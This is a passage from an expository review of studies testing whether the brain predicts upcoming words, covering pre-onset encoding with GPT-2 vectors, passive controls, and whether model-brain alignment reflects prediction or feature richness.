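Goldstein and colleagues' corrections don't solve the problem, because the sound of the speech before a word begins can still be predicted from the word's vector after they are applied. Schönmann and colleagues kept only the first occurrence of every word pair, which cut the Sherlock Holmes data to 43,670 words and the podcast from 5,136 to 4,110. Arbitrary vectors still predicted the sound before onset in all three sets of recordings. One likely reason is that "the dog", "a dog" and "his dog" are different pairs, so they all stay in the data and a regression can still learn that "dog" tends to follow a short, unstressed word.

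They also removed the previous word's information from each vector:

x̃_t = x_t − A · x_{t−1}

where regression chooses the matrix A so that A · x_{t−1} predicts x_t as well as possible. Within the vectors, this worked completely. The corrected vectors could no longer predict earlier vectors. But they could still predict earlier sounds, and did so better for predictable words in the two recordings of natural speech.

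The correction removes only what a linear regression can predict from the previous word's vector. The sound of the previous word is not a weighted sum of that vector's entries, so part of the sound can still be related to the corrected vector, x̃_t. If x̃_t still identifies "Holmes", a regression can link it to the sound of "Sherlock", which usually comes before "Holmes". The same applies to brain activity, because it also reflects the words a person has heard.

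The same explanation could also account for the result with GPT-2's wrong guesses, even though the listener never heard the guessed words. GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess's vector is related to those words whether or not the listener made the same guess. A passive control could test this too. If the vectors of wrong guesses also predict the speech sound before word onset, the finding doesn't show what listeners expected. Goldstein and colleagues also decoded words from brain activity before onset, and the same objection applies to those results. Schönmann and colleagues point out that a powerful nonlinear decoder may pick up even subtler regularities.

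A reviewer of their study asked whether learning such regularities is simply what prediction is. People do learn from the statistics of language, and this is probably how they come to predict words. Schönmann and colleagues reply that a brain can represent the words it hears without predicting the next one, just as a spectrogram does. Pre-onset encoding can't distinguish this kind of representation from prediction. They accept that people predict, and they cite many studies in which reading times and brain responses vary with a word's predictability. But those responses come after the word, which is why evidence from before onset seemed so valuable.

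They propose that pre-onset encoding should count as evidence of prediction only when it exceeds what a passive control produces. The published brain results for the podcast fail this test because the correlations for sound were higher. However, the comparison favors the sound, because sound measurements are nearly free of noise while brain recordings are very noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is strong. The brain recordings could therefore score below the sound even if the brain predicted every word. The test helps prevent false claims of prediction, but failing it is weak evidence that prediction is absent. A fairer version would first divide each score by its noise ceiling.

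### Whether the brain activates the next word early

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) tried to test for prediction more directly. They used the same Sherlock Holmes and podcast recordings, so their results don't come from new listeners. They took their vectors from the eighth layer of GPT-2 small and reduced each one to 50 numbers.

Pre-onset encoding again remained after the usual corrections, and after a stronger one that removed the information from the previous eight words (about two seconds). Azizpour and colleagues conclude that correlations between neighbouring vectors can't explain the effect. Given the results with speech sound, that doesn't follow, because correcting the vectors leaves the regularities in the brain data intact.

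The researchers mainly tested whether the brain's activity before a word resembles its response to the word. If listeners activate "vet" early, a regression fitted to the response after onset should also work on activity before onset. They fitted a regression at each moment and tested it at all the others, a method called temporal generalisation. A regression fitted at the peak of the response, about 300 milliseconds after onset, worked before onset only in a narrow window that reached back at most 400 milliseconds. When the researchers removed from the earlier activity everything they could predict from the later activity, this overlap disappeared, but pre-onset encoding remained largely intact.

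Azizpour and colleagues also adapted Caucheteux and colleagues' test to these faster recordings, adding the vectors of future words to the current word's vector. The next word's vector improved the predictions of brain activity only once the person had heard that word. The vectors of previous words also improved the predictions, and continued to do so after the current word had begun. They conclude that the brain doesn't activate upcoming words early but keeps earlier ones active for a while. They suggest that fMRI gave a different result because it is slow and mostly reflects the broader meaning of a passage.

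eLife, the journal that published the study with its reviews, judged the evidence for the central conclusion incomplete. In the reviews of *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, one reviewer objects that a prediction needn't look like the response to the word itself. The brain might represent an expected word more abstractly, or as a range of possibilities, and change the format once the word arrives. The temporal generalisation results rule out only an early copy of the normal response. This is especially relevant to syntax, since an expectation of "a noun" would probably look quite different from the response to "vet".

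Azizpour and colleagues accept the point about temporal generalisation but argue that their other test covers abstract predictions too. If the brain represented the next word in any form that a linear regression can read, adding that word's vector should have helped. This reply is weaker than it seems for GPT-2's vectors, because the current word's vector already contains a prediction of the next word. The next word's vector therefore adds mainly what GPT-2 couldn't predict, and listeners probably couldn't predict most of that either.

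This may also explain why Goldstein and colleagues found an improvement before onset when they added the upcoming word's vector in the podcast recordings. They used arbitrary vectors, which contain no predictions. But when Azizpour and colleagues repeated their test on the MEG data with GloVe vectors, which also don't contain a prediction based on the sentence, they again found no improvement from future words.

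The reviewers also raised practical problems. GPT-2 received only 50 tokens of context, far fewer than in earlier studies. The analysis left out multi-token words, which tend to be longer and rarer, and included few significance tests. One reviewer doubted that the results show earlier words staying active, because people often recognise a word only around its end, when the next one is starting. Azizpour and colleagues promised to rerun the analyses with longer contexts and all the words. They also acknowledged that the remaining regularities between words might explain the remaining pre-onset encoding, which brings them close to Schönmann and colleagues' position.

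### Useful features or prediction

The case that brains work like GPT-2 rests on both pre-onset encoding and the close fit between brain activity and vectors from models trained to predict words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) argue that these vectors fit brain activity because they capture a wide variety of linguistic properties, which would be useful for understanding language whether or not the brain predicts upcoming words. They found that a representation's ability to predict future words was neither the only nor the best explanation of how well it matched the brain. Within a single language model, the representations that were best at predicting future words were worse models of the brain than others.

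*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) supports this with fMRI and ECoG data. The layer that best predicted the next token was not the layer that best fit the recordings. Across each model's layers, the fit almost always tracked the richness of a layer's features at least as closely as it tracked next-token performance.

Defenders of prediction can reasonably reply that GPT-2's last layer has to predict particular tokens, while a brain that predicts may instead anticipate meanings or grammatical categories. Middle layers could then match the brain better than the last one. People and models may also both learn useful features through prediction, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

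If so, however, a good fit is no longer evidence for prediction in particular, because a model could learn the same features another way. BERT, for instance, learns by filling in missing words, and Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for left-to-right models over models like BERT. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' study, Antonello (2026) makes the more general point that encoding models measure only correlations, and calls for experiments that test causes.

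### Passive controls for GPT-2

GPT-2 predicts upcoming words, but under Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, a probe may find only the recent words in its vectors and make the prediction itself from those. Schönmann and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of the brain, where either the brain or the regression could be making the prediction.

A passive control can measure how much the regularities of the text contribute. If the target is the number of open nodes three words later, a researcher could train the same kind of probe on the sound of the current word. This probe would probably score above chance, because pauses and changes of pitch tend to mark the ends of phrases and so give some information about what can follow. A probe trained on static vectors of the last few words would probably score higher. The variance that these controls explain can be accounted for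 without assuming that GPT-2 predicts anything.

This comparison is fairer than the one between brain activity and sound because GPT-2's vectors have no measurement noise. An untrained GPT-2 is an especially strict passive control because it receives the whole prefix but has not learned to predict. It is also the last of the ordered baselines for probes.

Subtracting the recent words from GPT-2's vectors is not an adequate substitute, because the labels are still related to the earlier words. A probe might therefore still predict open nodes, just as the corrected word vectors still predicted speech sound.

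Brain researchers use the vector of a later word to predict earlier brain activity. Success at the same test within GPT-2 would not be evidence of anticipation, because attention carries information about "bit" into the vector at "vet". The vector at "vet" could therefore help reconstruct the vector at "bit" even in a model that never predicted a word. A test of upcoming structure has to start from the vector at "bit" and predict something about "vet".
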